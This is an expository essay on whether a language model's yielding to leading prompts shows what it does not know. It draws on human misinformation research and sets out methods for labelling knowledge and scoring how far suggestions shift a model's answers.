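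Across the literature, better memory does not seem to protect people from misinformation. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, found that the misinformation effect was larger in studies whose control groups were more accurate. In the office example, if only people without the memory yielded, better memory would shrink the effect, because there would be fewer people to mislead. The correlation suggests that much of the effect comes from people who could have answered correctly. It doesn't show that people yield less when they know less, because the effect is measured as a loss of accuracy, and people who remember nothing have few correct answers to lose, especially if they must recall the detail unaided.

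One reason witnesses go wrong is that they confuse two sources. According to source-monitoring theories, a person may remember both the hammer and the screwdriver but forget that the screwdriver came from the written account. Tversky and Tuchin found some support for this. In the misled condition, 19% of students said they had seen both the original item and the suggested one. In the control condition, 10% accepted both the original and a new item, so guessing probably accounts for some of the 19%. In a 1989 experiment, Lindsay and Johnson asked witnesses where each detail had come from, and the misinformation effect disappeared.

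Tversky and Tuchin had students rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Those who wrongly accepted the suggested item were more confident on average (3.6) than those who correctly rejected it (3.0).

People may accept even an obviously false suggestion. Earlier research had found that people resist blatant misinformation, but O'Donnell and Chan did not find this resistance in a replication that Loftus (2025) discusses in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*.

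### Warnings that restore the right answer

A warning can reveal whether a misled witness still has the memory. If the experimenter waits until just before the test to say that the account may contain errors, the warning can affect how the witness searches their memory and what they report, but not what they already stored. A witness who then recalls the hammer must have had the memory all along, unless they guessed.

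Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers on such warnings. In studies that tested people with and without a warning, the warning raised the accuracy of misled participants from 51.5% to 63.3%, while accuracy in the control groups fell from 74.7% to 71.4%. Without a warning, misled participants were 23.2 points less accurate than the control groups, so the warning recovered about half of the lost accuracy. It also reduced acceptance of the false detail from 42.3% to 28.5%.

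These gains are evidence of memory only if the warning does not give away the answer. In the office example, if the experimenter says that the tool was not a screwdriver and then offers a hammer or a screwdriver, all 100 people will choose the hammer, including the 60 who never stored it. The warning helps much less when a witness must recall the tool without options. Blank and Launay also note that a warning can give away the answer in two-choice tests, but these tests supplied only four of their 40 measurements of memory for the original detail after a warning. About 40% came from recall tests, where the benefit was about as large as in recognition tests. Most of the recovered answers therefore probably reflect real memories.

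The most effective warnings explained why the experimenter had planted false details. No significant misinformation effect remained after these warnings, but just three papers used them, and their advantage over other warnings was only marginally significant in a more cautious analysis. This result fits the earlier finding that warnings on the Gudjonsson scale mostly reduced yielding on details that respondents knew were absent.

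A witness who does not give the right answer after a warning may have no memory of it, but the memory may also be blocked, or the witness may still trust the misleading account. Continued errors are therefore weaker evidence that the memory is missing than a recovered answer is that the witness has it.

### Why people go along with what they can see is wrong

In 1955 the social psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming: informational influence, in which a person treats what others say as evidence about the world, and normative influence, in which a person goes along to meet others' expectations or avoid their disapproval. A witness who accepts the stop sign because she assumes the questionnaire's writer knew what was there is under informational influence. If she remembers a yield sign but agrees to the stop sign to avoid contradicting the experimenter,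 the influence is normative, and forensic psychologists would call her response compliance.

Deutsch and Gerard had students match the lengths of lines after other people had given wrong answers. Students conformed less when they answered anonymously, which is consistent with some of them wanting to avoid standing out. They conformed more when they had to judge from memory. But some still conformed when they were anonymous and could see the lines, so conforming did not require a weak memory or an audience.

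Only informational influence gives a clear reason to expect more yielding where knowledge is missing, and even that can sway someone who knows the answer but trusts the source more. The office example shows how much this can weaken a test. Of the 55 misled people who choose the screwdriver, 45 do not remember the hammer, so choosing it raises the probability of a missing memory from 60% to 82%. If 25 of the 40 people who remember the hammer had trusted the account, instead of 10, the probability would rise only to 64%, and yielding would be very weak evidence of a missing memory.

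In 1996 Robert Baron, Joseph Vandello and Bethany Brunsman showed that the effect of a question's difficulty on yielding can depend on how much accuracy matters. Participants saw a picture of a suspect and tried to pick him out of a line-up after two people working for the researchers had named the wrong man. Some had a good look at the pictures and others only a glimpse. The researchers told some participants that this was a pilot study, and others that the police would use the test and that the most accurate participants would win $20.

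When little was at stake, participants conformed about equally often on the easy task (33%) and the hard one (35%). When accuracy mattered, conformity fell to 16% on the easy task and rose to 51% on the hard one. The higher stakes presumably gave people a reason to keep their answer when they could see it for themselves, and to use whatever information the others might have when they could not.

If the hard line-ups count as unknown questions and the easy ones as known, the AUROC formula gives 0.51 with low stakes and 0.68 with high stakes. So with the same people, pictures and wrong answers, yielding could be either useless or moderately informative as a sign of missing knowledge, depending on the instructions. A tester could tell a language model that accuracy matters and check whether it yields less on questions it knows. But the model has no prize to win, so its answers might not change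 in the same way.

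## Establishing what the model does not know before testing it

To find out whether yielding reveals ignorance, a tester must first sort questions into known and unknown in some other way. These labels must come from neutral prompts, because labels based on how the model reacts to suggestions would automatically agree with the test. Every labelling method mislabels some questions, and a test can look much better or worse depending on the method.

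### Five states a fact can be in

A model can store a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

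GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models could reason before answering, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. So a fact can be in at least five states:

- Known and stable: the model gives the right answer almost every time, however the tester words the question.
- Weakly held: the model often gives the right answer, but other answers are common too.
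- Stored but not produced: the model has the fact but rarely or never gives it in reply to the question.
- Absent: the model has no stored answer and guesses, usually differently each time.
- Replaced by a confident error: the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time.

If knowing a fact means reliably answering a neutral question about it, the last three states all count as not knowing. But models in these states may respond differently to a suggestion. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble producing answers to the reversed questions, but no more trouble recognising the answers among four options. A model that cannot name Oasis might therefore still reject the wrong band when a user suggests it. For the same reason, labels from open-ended questions do not carry over to a multiple-choice test.

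Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found more extreme cases where a model stores a fact but does not produce it. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small models, and on 56% of the questions every answer was wrong. They then added the right answer to the candidates and had a classifier score them all from the model's internal activations. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

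One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The classifier ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the BMW answers.

### One answer or many

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model each question once and check the answer. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) label a question as known if the model answers it correctly when picking the most probable token at each step. They call this "a heuristic indicator of internal knowledge, rather than an absolute measure".

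The main weakness of labelling a question as known when the model answers it correctly is that some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will guess about 10 of the other 40 correctly, so it will not know the answers to about 10 of the 70 questions labelled known, or 14%.

Repeated sampling exposes most lucky guesses, because a guessing model usually gives different answers. But if the tester checks only whether the samples agree, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently will look like knowledge. The table uses invented sample answers to show how the two methods would label ten questions. The agreement method labels a question as known if at least nine of ten samples match.

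| Question | First answer | Ten samples | Label from one answer | Label from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet is the largest in the solar system? | Jupiter (right) | Jupiter 10 | Known | Known |
| Which ocean is the Java Trench in? | Indian (right) | Indian 10 | Known | Known |
| What is a solid with five flat faces called? | Pentahedron (right) | Pentahedron 9, pentagon 1 | Known | Known |
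| What is the national animal of Greenland? | Polar bear (right) | Polar bear 6, Arctic fox 4 | Known | Unknown |
| Which ocean is the Diamantina Trench in? | Indian (right) | Indian 4, Pacific 3, Southern 3 | Known | Unknown |
| In which city was Barack Obama born? | Chicago (wrong) | Chicago 10 | Unknown | Known |
| Which company makes the Volvo B58 bus? | BMW (wrong) | BMW 9, Volvo 1 | Unknown | Known |
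| Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | The Stone Roses (wrong) | Five different bands | Unknown | Unknown |
| In what year was Kang Ji-hwan born? | 1980 (wrong) | Seven different years | Unknown | Unknown |
| In which city was Brenda Johnston born? | Portland (wrong) | Six different cities | Unknown | Unknown |

Each method labels five of the ten questions as known, but the two disagree on four. The single-answer method labels a weakly held fact (Greenland) and a lucky guess (the Diamantina Trench) as known, while the agreement method does the same for two errors that the model makes consistently (Obama and the Volvo).

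Errors that a model repeats consistently are a serious problem for methods based on agreement between its answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected questions on which a model's most probable answer and 15 samples were all the same and wrong. They tried to detect these errors with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC for telling errors from correct answers was 0.88 when the errors varied between samples and 0.46 when they did not. The second figure was bound to be poor because Tan and colleagues chose errors with no spread. More worryingly, larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the consistent ones, or slightly more.

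Letting a model reason before it answers makes its errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions with reasoning switched on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. If n of the samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the chance of a match is

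C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With four wrong samples, three of them identical, C is 6/12, or 0.5. Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8B model on graduate-level science questions. The models also made fewer errors when they reasoned, so agreement kept some value. But a tester should collect the labels with the same reasoning setting as the test, because reasoning changes both what a model can recall and how much its errors vary.

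In multiple-choice tests, a model's samples sometimes agree only because it tends to pick the option in a certain position. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding (2026) in which shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Shuffling the options between samples prevents a tendency to pick "B" from being mistaken for knowledge.

### Labels that do not depend on the model's answers

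Asking about invented people or places guarantees that the model has no stored answer. However, an invented name may look fake, and the model may then react to the odd name instead of to its lack of knowledge. A more ordinary name may belong to someone real. Questions about invented people also have no right answer, so they partly test the separate ability to detect that a question is unanswerable.

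Real but obscure subjects avoid these problems. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B about subjects from the database Wikidata and sorted them by monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often they appear in training data. In the least popular group, 95% of the answers were wrong, so obscurity was a good sign that the model did not know the answer. Popularity was a poor sign that it did, since only 52% of the answers in the most popular group were right.

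Frequency is a less useful guide to what stronger models do not know. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and could directly recall 84.6% of those. For the least-viewed fifth, it had stored 94.5% and could directly recall 63.3% of those. A tester who labelled the rare facts as unknown would therefore be wrong about more than half of them.

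Page views are a stand-in for how often a topic appears in training data, because few developers publish that data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the word sequences in each statement occurred in the OLMo models' training data, which is public. But a count cannot show what a model retained, and the paper also found that the amount of training data on a topic did not explain how robustly a model represented it.

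When nobody has checked the answers, a tester can treat a larger model's answers as correct, as one test of how readily models copy a planted answer does. This misses mistakes that both models make. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated 9.6% of the consistent errors made by Qwen2.5 14B. If that rate is typical, the tester would count about one in ten of the smaller model's consistent errors as knowledge. Even a reference model that was always right would show only that the smaller model's answer was correct, not that the smaller model knew it.

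### Reading the model's activations

Researchers can also use a classifier to detect knowledge from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Cheang and colleagues found that such classifiers mainly detect whether the model is drawing on stored information about the subject, regardless of whether the answer is true. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together can use that association to say correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there.

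To identify errors of the second kind, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. A large change meant the error depended on an association with the subject. About 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors were of this kind. The classifiers separated these errors from correct answers with AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for the other errors. Subject popularity did no better than chance at separating the associated errors from correct answers (AUROC 0.48).

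These results seem to conflict with those of Gekhman and colleagues, whose classifier picked out correct answers that the model never gave, but the two studies used different tasks. Cheang and colleagues had to separate right answers from wrong ones across many questions, where a general sign of familiarity helps. Gekhman and colleagues ranked candidate answers to the same question, and success at this is better evidence that the model has stored the particular fact. However, their method requires the correct answer, a trained classifier and access to the model's internals.

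Activation-based labels also depend on wording. Haller and colleagues trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones, then retrained and retested them on statements that had typos or unusual word order, or were translated into French and Spanish. The classifiers performed worse as the text became less like ordinary training text, even on questions that the model had answered correctly.

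### Separating knowledge from certainty

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies a model's wrong answers by whether the model has the right information and how certain it is of those answers.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Simhi and colleagues collected six answers to each question, the most probable one and five samples. They labelled a question as known if all six were right and unknown if all six were wrong, and dropped the rest. Llama 3.1 8B got all six right on 66.0% of questions from the trivia set TriviaQA and all six wrong on 30.6%, with mixed answers on only 3.4%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the figures were 30.8%, 64.4% and 4.8%.

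They then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some told the model to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user, and one described a student who only needed to pass a test. None suggested an answer. The three models now answered between 4% and 14% of the known questions incorrectly. Mistral 7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when told to be precise. Some of these errors may have come from the format, since the new prompts contained one worked example instead of three. If a model gets a few known questions wrong under a leading prompt, the tester should check how many it gets wrong under a neutral rewording.

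Simhi and colleagues checked their labels by steering, or adjusting the model's activations in a direction associated with correct answers. Steering can help a model produce a fact it has stored, but should not add one it lacks. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions labeled known and 5% to 7% on those labeled unknown. The difference supports the labels, but steering failed on most errors of both kinds, so it cannot show whether a model knows a particular fact.

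Of the errors models made despite having the knowledge, 9% to 43% were made with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. By the threshold argument, a model should yield to suggestions when its certainty is low and resist them when its certainty is high, whether or not it has the knowledge.

### How often labelling methods disagree

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of finding knowledge gaps in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One method used the probability of the answer, another used the model's stated confidence, and a third used a classifier trained on the model's activations. The other three involved asking the model whether its answer was correct, asking whether it needed more information, or adding "none of the above" to the answer options.

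They applied each method to the same questions before and after a trivial change: extra spaces, typos, shuffled options or an added example question. To measure consistency, they divided the number of questions labelled known both times by the number labelled known at least once. They did the same for unknown questions and took the harmonic mean of the two ratios. In the ten-question table, the two methods agree that three questions are known and three are unknown, and disagree on the other four. Both ratios are therefore 3/7, which gives an overlap of 0.43, although the methods agree on 60% of the labels.

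For Mistral 7B on MMLU, a set of exam questions, the overlap for the answer-probability method was 0.74 after adding spaces and 0.40 after shuffling the options. Asking the model whether it needed more information gave an overlap of 0.74 with extra spaces but only 0.04 with an added example. The response in that example was that no more information was needed, and Mistral probably copied it.

Different methods also gave conflicting labels. Stated confidence and "none of the above" gave Mistral the same label on 54% of MMLU questions, but on only 7% of questions in HellaSwag, a set about everyday situations. Labels were not reliably more consistent for larger models.

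Some of this disagreement comes from badly chosen thresholds. To turn a confidence score into a label, Zhao and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on a separate set of questions. It was sometimes as high as 0.98, which labels nearly every question unknown, or as low as 0.01, which labels nearly every question known. Replacing extreme thresholds with 0.5 raised one overlap from 0.05 to 0.48. AUROC evaluates a score without a threshold, but it still needs every question to be labelled known or unknown.

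A stable overall score can hide these problems. When Mistral judged its own answers, a standard measure of how well the method found knowledge gaps was 0.50 both before and after small changes to the prompt. Yet the overlap after shuffling the options was only 0.46, so the method found different gaps with about the same success.

### When the label is another uncertainty detector

In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) count a question as within a model's knowledge if the entropy of the model's response is below a threshold. By this definition, a confident wrong answer also counts as knowledge. They tested entropy on three human-written sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, and it classified 67% to 70% correctly, averaged over the two kinds.

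Validating a leading prompt against labels based on entropy is circular. Entropy is low when one answer has a large lead over the others, and a large lead also makes a model resist suggestions. Both measures track that lead, so the test will score well even if neither tracks ignorance. The AUROC of 0.85 calculated earlier from the economics results of Guo and colleagues has this limitation.

Suppose the model in the ten-question table yields only on the five questions where its samples disagreed. The test then has an AUROC of 1.0 against the agreement labels. Under the one-answer labels, the model yields on three of the five unknown questions and two of the five known ones, so the AUROC is 0.60.

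A better label is based on how often the model answers correctly over repeated samples. The tester could sample ten answers, varying the wording and the order of any options, and count a question as known if at least nine are right and unknown if at most one is. In the table, that leaves three known questions and five unknown ones. The model yields on none of the known questions and three of the unknown ones, so the AUROC is 0.80. The two unknown questions on which it does not yield are about Obama's birthplace and the maker of the Volvo, and both had been labeled as known based on agreement.

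This label excludes the Greenland and Diamantina questions, where the samples were mixed. Leaving them out makes the test look better than it would in use, because a model may well yield on a weakly held fact that it usually gets right. The tester should therefore report separate yield rates for mixed questions and for confident errors.

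## Choosing the leading prompt and measuring how far the answer moves

After labelling the questions, the tester must choose a leading prompt and decide how to score the response. How strong the prompt should be depends on the model, because a sentence that barely affects one model can change almost all of another's answers.

### Forms of leading prompt

Researchers use five main forms. In the table, the neutral question is which planet is the largest in the solar system.

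| Form | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed answer | The question, followed by "I think it's Saturn" | Weigh the user's answer against its own before replying |
| Planted document | A passage that calls Saturn the largest planet, followed by the question | Answer from the passage or from what it learned in training |
| Bare challenge | After it answers Jupiter: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." | Keep its answer or find another without help |
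| Counter-suggestion | After it answers Jupiter: "I think the answer is Saturn." | Choose between the answer it has given and a named rival |
| Planted premise | "Who discovered that Saturn is larger than Jupiter?" | Notice and correct a false claim that the question does not ask about |

The form of the leading prompt determines what the tester can measure. A bare challenge names no alternative, so the tester can record whether the answer shifts but not whether the model yields to a suggested answer. Yao and colleagues therefore counted only how often a model abandoned a correct answer after such a challenge. The model responds to a planted premise with a name or a correction, so the tester has to ask separately, in neutral words, which planet is larger. The other three forms name a rival answer, so the tester can compare that answer's probability with and without the suggestion.

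A hint can also suggest an answer without stating it. *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs* (Dang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests models that accept images as well as text. In one example, the image shows a blue bus, and the prompt includes the remark that blue buses are rare in cities.

The tester must also choose which wrong answer to suggest. Yao and colleagues drew it at random from the wrong options, while Shapira and colleagues used the one that another model rated most plausible. A plausible wrong answer starts closer in probability to the right one, so a smaller shift is enough to make the model prefer it.

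### How a suggestion changes the odds

Consider a question with two options. The odds on the model's own answer are its probability divided by the probability of the other option. By Bayes' rule, a suggestion of the other option changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before / w

The weight w is the probability of the suggestion if the suggested answer is right, divided by its probability if the model's own answer is right. For a source that is right 80% of the time on two-option questions, w should be 0.8/0.2, or 4. The formula is useful even if the model does not reason this way, because w can stand for the factor by which the odds fell. The gap from the threshold argument is then the logarithm of the odds, and the push is the logarithm of w. The model's preferred answer changes when w is greater than the odds.

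Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to an answer it knows and 0.55 to one it holds weakly, which gives odds of 19 and about 1.22. A suggestion with a weight of 4 divides the odds by 4, reducing them to 4.75 and 0.31, or probabilities of 0.83 and 0.23. The model keeps the known answer and changes the weak one, as the test requires. At a weight of 50, the probability of the known answer also falls below one half, to 0.28, so the model changes both answers and the test can't show which one it knew.

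A tester who sees only the response to the suggestion could therefore hardly tell a weak answer from a known one. The weak answer ends at 0.23 under a weight of 4, and the known answer ends at 0.28 under a weight of 50.

The next table shows how well yielding would separate known from weak questions if they all started at these two probabilities. One AUROC column assumes the tester reads off the model's most probable answer, and the other assumes the tester samples one answer after the suggestion.

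| Weight | Known answer | Weak answer | AUROC, most probable answer | AUROC, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no suggestion) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

If the tester takes the most probable answer, any weight between 1.22 and 19 separates the questions perfectly. If the tester samples one answer instead, the best weight is the square root of the product of the two odds, √(19 × 1.22), or about 4.8. Real questions start at many different probabilities, so no weight will separate them perfectly, but suggestions that are too strong or too weak should still separate them less well.

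Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found an extreme case of a suggestion that was too strong. They gave models a planted statement followed by a question, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall at least 85% of capitals when nothing in the prompt contradicted them. Yet Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital to the planted one on 0.0% of 2,000 prompts. Keeping the planted statement but replacing the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" raised the figure to 95.0%, although the model's knowledge was the same. The tester should therefore keep the question format fixed and check it on questions the model can already answer before using it on others.

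### How well models fit the odds formula

If a suggestion has a constant weight, it should lower the log odds by the same amount whatever probability the model starts from. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* on three reasoning models with two to four billion parameters. For each model, they chose 800 exam questions and one option per question to suggest. They then sampled 200 or 500 answers with and without a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought this option was the answer.

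On average, the models behaved much as the formula predicts. For starting probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the researchers fitted a line relating the suggested option's log-odds with the hint to its log-odds without it. All the slopes were between 0.9 and 1.1, close to the slope of 1 that a constant shift would produce. In two of the models, even the dog's opinion raised the log-odds by an average of at least 2, which corresponds to a weight of at least about 7. The formula also extends to questions with four options, because the hint left the relative probabilities of the other three nearly unchanged.

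This result agrees with the threshold argument and means that the size of the shift is not itself a sign of missing knowledge. The leading prompt therefore indirectly measures where the answer started, which the tester could also learn by asking the neutral question many times. Its main advantage is that it needs fewer responses. Dang and colleagues report that a stable estimate of how consistently a model answers takes 5 to 15 responses, whereas a comparison with and without a suggestion takes two.

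The average shift obscures large differences between questions. In the experiment by Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, some answers moved far more than others from the same starting point, and the same ones tended to move whether the hint came from the friend or the dog, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 between the shifts. How far a suggestion moves an answer therefore depends on the question as well as on the suggestion's wording and source.

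A model may also give a suggestion more or less weight than it deserves as evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), opposing advice changed a model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have changed an ideal Bayesian observer's, while supporting advice changed it 1.1 times as much. High initial confidence still gave some protection against opposing advice, as the odds formula predicts.

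Starting odds may not be a full description of how firmly a model holds an answer. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a coin to separate what an observer believes from how much evidence the belief rests on. An observer who begins with no view of the coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses should expect heads on the next toss with probability

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Four heads in eight tosses and 32 heads in 64 both give an estimated probability of heads of 0.5. Eight more heads would raise the first estimate to 0.72 and the second only to 0.55. If models hold facts in a similar way, two answers with the same probability could respond differently to the same suggestion.

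### Separating weak knowledge from deference

The odds formula suggests two ways to tell whether an answer changed because the model held it weakly or because the suggestion carried too much weight. Both are inferences, not experimental findings.

Control questions help check the weight. If the model gives its answers to them a probability of at least 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) and still yields on most, the weight must usually be greater than 19. Yielding on any other question is then almost no evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. If the model keeps almost all of its control answers, a yield elsewhere suggests that the answer started with lower odds.

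Graded suggestions let the tester vary how strongly a prompt pushes towards an answer. The table shows the probability that two invented models give to their original answers after a suggestion. Both models start with the same answers and probabilities, 0.95 for a known answer and 0.55 for a weak one, but model B gives suggestions far more weight than model A does.

| Suggestion | Weight in A | A, known | A, weak | Weight in B | B, known | B, weak |
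|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One of the options is Saturn" | 2 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| "I think the answer is Saturn" | 4 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| "I insist the answer is Saturn" | 8 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The first sentence separates the known answer from the weak one in both models. The second separates them in model A but changes both answers in model B. The tester could therefore start with a very weak suggestion, strengthen it until the model begins to change its answers to the control questions, and then use the strongest version that leaves those answers unchanged.

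Yao and colleagues built such a series for a different purpose. The user said that the answer "might be" a given option, that it "is", that they were "quite sure" or that they "insist". The researchers also included a sentence that listed the option without endorsing it. Measured by the push, this mention had between a third and three-quarters of the effect of the user's insistence. Much of the effect therefore comes from naming the option in the prompt, and the tester should measure that part separately.

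The series covers a narrow range in some models. For the Llama 3.1 models, the strongest suggestion had only about three to seven times the weight of the weakest (a difference of one or two units of log-odds), which may not be enough to rank questions by how firmly the model holds its answers.

A tester can also strengthen a statement by repeating it. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), each further example in a prompt adds less to the log-odds. But repetition may give the tester too little control. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, the openly available Pythia models preferred it on 85% to 97% of prompts. Four or eight copies added little.

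Even a perfect series has a limit. Suppose, as Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues found, that some questions are easier to sway than others whoever makes the suggestion. The result is then

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) − ln(weight of the wording) − ease of swaying this question

The first and last terms are the same for every wording, so the tester can learn their difference but not either term alone. If the model gives way early on a question, it may not know the answer, or it may be unusually easy to sway on that question. Only its answers to the neutral question can distinguish these cases. Control questions can't, because they measure the weight only on other questions.

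The material in the suggestion also needs to be matched across easy and hard questions. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) put 100 statements into the prompt and then asked 21 models whether certain true statements were true. They tested each model with statements about things from fiction, such as the city of Bikini Bottom, and with statements about things with newly invented names, such as the city of Norminsk. The invented names generally unsettled true beliefs more, and models often withdrew more than half of the beliefs they had previously affirmed. A tester who uses unfamiliar names in the hard questions and familiar ones in the easy questions could therefore create a difference unrelated to what the model knows.

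### Flip rate, misleading rate and log-odds change

The simplest score is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the suggested answer replaces the model's own. If the tester samples answers, some of these changes would have happened without the suggestion. A model that gives one option a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45 will choose the second 45% of the time when nothing is suggested. The tester should therefore ask the neutral question again in a new conversation and compare the flip rate with how often the model changes to the same answer by chance.

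Dang and colleagues use the misleading rate, which tracks whether answers are correct:

misleading rate = answers that go from right to wrong / answers that were right at first

If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a misleading prompt makes it switch to a wrong answer on 21 of those 70, the rate is 21/70, or 30%. The same calculation works for answers that change from wrong to right or stay the same.

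Across nine sets of questions, 12 openly available models changed about 65% of their right answers when the prompt presented a wrong option as correct. They changed about 83% of their wrong answers when the prompt gave the correct option. If right answers count as known and wrong ones as unknown, the AUROC for using changed answers to detect what the models don't know is 0.59. This probably overstates how well the test works, because the correct option is likely easier to accept than a wrong one.

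The misleading rate has a more serious drawback for a test of missing knowledge. When the model changes Kang Ji-hwan's birth year from 1980 to 1990, both answers are wrong, so the change does not count as misleading. The flip rate does include such changes, which are the kind of yield the tester is looking for.

Training can also lower the misleading rate without adding much knowledge. Dang and colleagues assembled a benchmark from questions on which at least six of the 12 models had yielded to misleading prompts, then trained the models on 2,000 examples of such prompts. On the benchmark, the average misleading rate fell from 67% to 7% for prompts that named an answer, and from 81% to 33% for indirect hints. Accuracy rose by only about five percentage points. A low rate after such training mostly shows that the model has learned to resist this kind of prompt.

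The change in log-odds gives more information than a count of changed answers, because it includes shifts too small to change the answer. *BASIL* (2025) measures this change in two steps, first from the neutral question to one that includes a third party's belief, then to one in which the user holds that belief. The two changes add up to the total, so the tester can see how much of it comes from attributing the belief to the user.

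Log-odds are hard to estimate when a model nearly always gives the same answer. If the answer appears k times in n samples, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues estimate its log-odds as

ln[(k + ½) / (n − k + ½)]

The added halves keep the result finite when every sample agrees. The largest possible value is about 6.9 with 500 samples, but only about 3.0 with ten, or odds of 21 to 1. The tester therefore cannot tell from ten matching answers whether the model's probability is 0.95 or 0.999. This matters for control questions, where the tester needs to know how much pressure from a leading prompt the answers should resist.

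### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, devised two scores that take account of every possible answer. The persuasion score measures the effect of one context, meaning a piece of text placed before the question. For a context c and a question q, it is

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) ln[p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

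Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a after that context, and p(a | q) is its average probability over all the contexts in the experiment. The score is zero if the context leaves every answer at its average probability, and it rises as the probabilities move away from their averages. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits.

The susceptibility score belongs to the question and is the average persuasion score over all contexts:

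χ(q) = Σ p(c) ψ(c, q)

In the two-option example, suppose half of the contexts support the model's answer and half oppose it, each with a weight of 4. The weak answer's probability rises from 0.55 to 0.83 after a supporting context and falls to 0.23 after an opposing one. The average of these two results is 0.53. The persuasion score of the opposing context is 0.23 ln(0.23/0.53) + 0.77 ln(0.77/0.47), or about 0.19. The supporting context scores about 0.20, and the question's susceptibility is about 0.19 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two options.

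| Susceptibility in nats | Contexts with weight 4 | Contexts with weight 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer, 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Weak answer, 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.60 |

Within each column, the weak answer scores higher than the known one, as it should. But the known answer under a weight of 50 scores higher than the weak answer under a weight of 4. Susceptibility therefore mixes weak knowledge with deference, as the flip rate does, so a tester cannot use it to compare what two models know.

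The choice of baseline can also mislead, because the scores compare each context with the average over contexts, not with the model's answer to the neutral question. If every context claimed that Kang was born in 1990 and the model yielded to each one equally, each response would equal the average and the susceptibility would be zero. The tester therefore needs contexts that support different answers.

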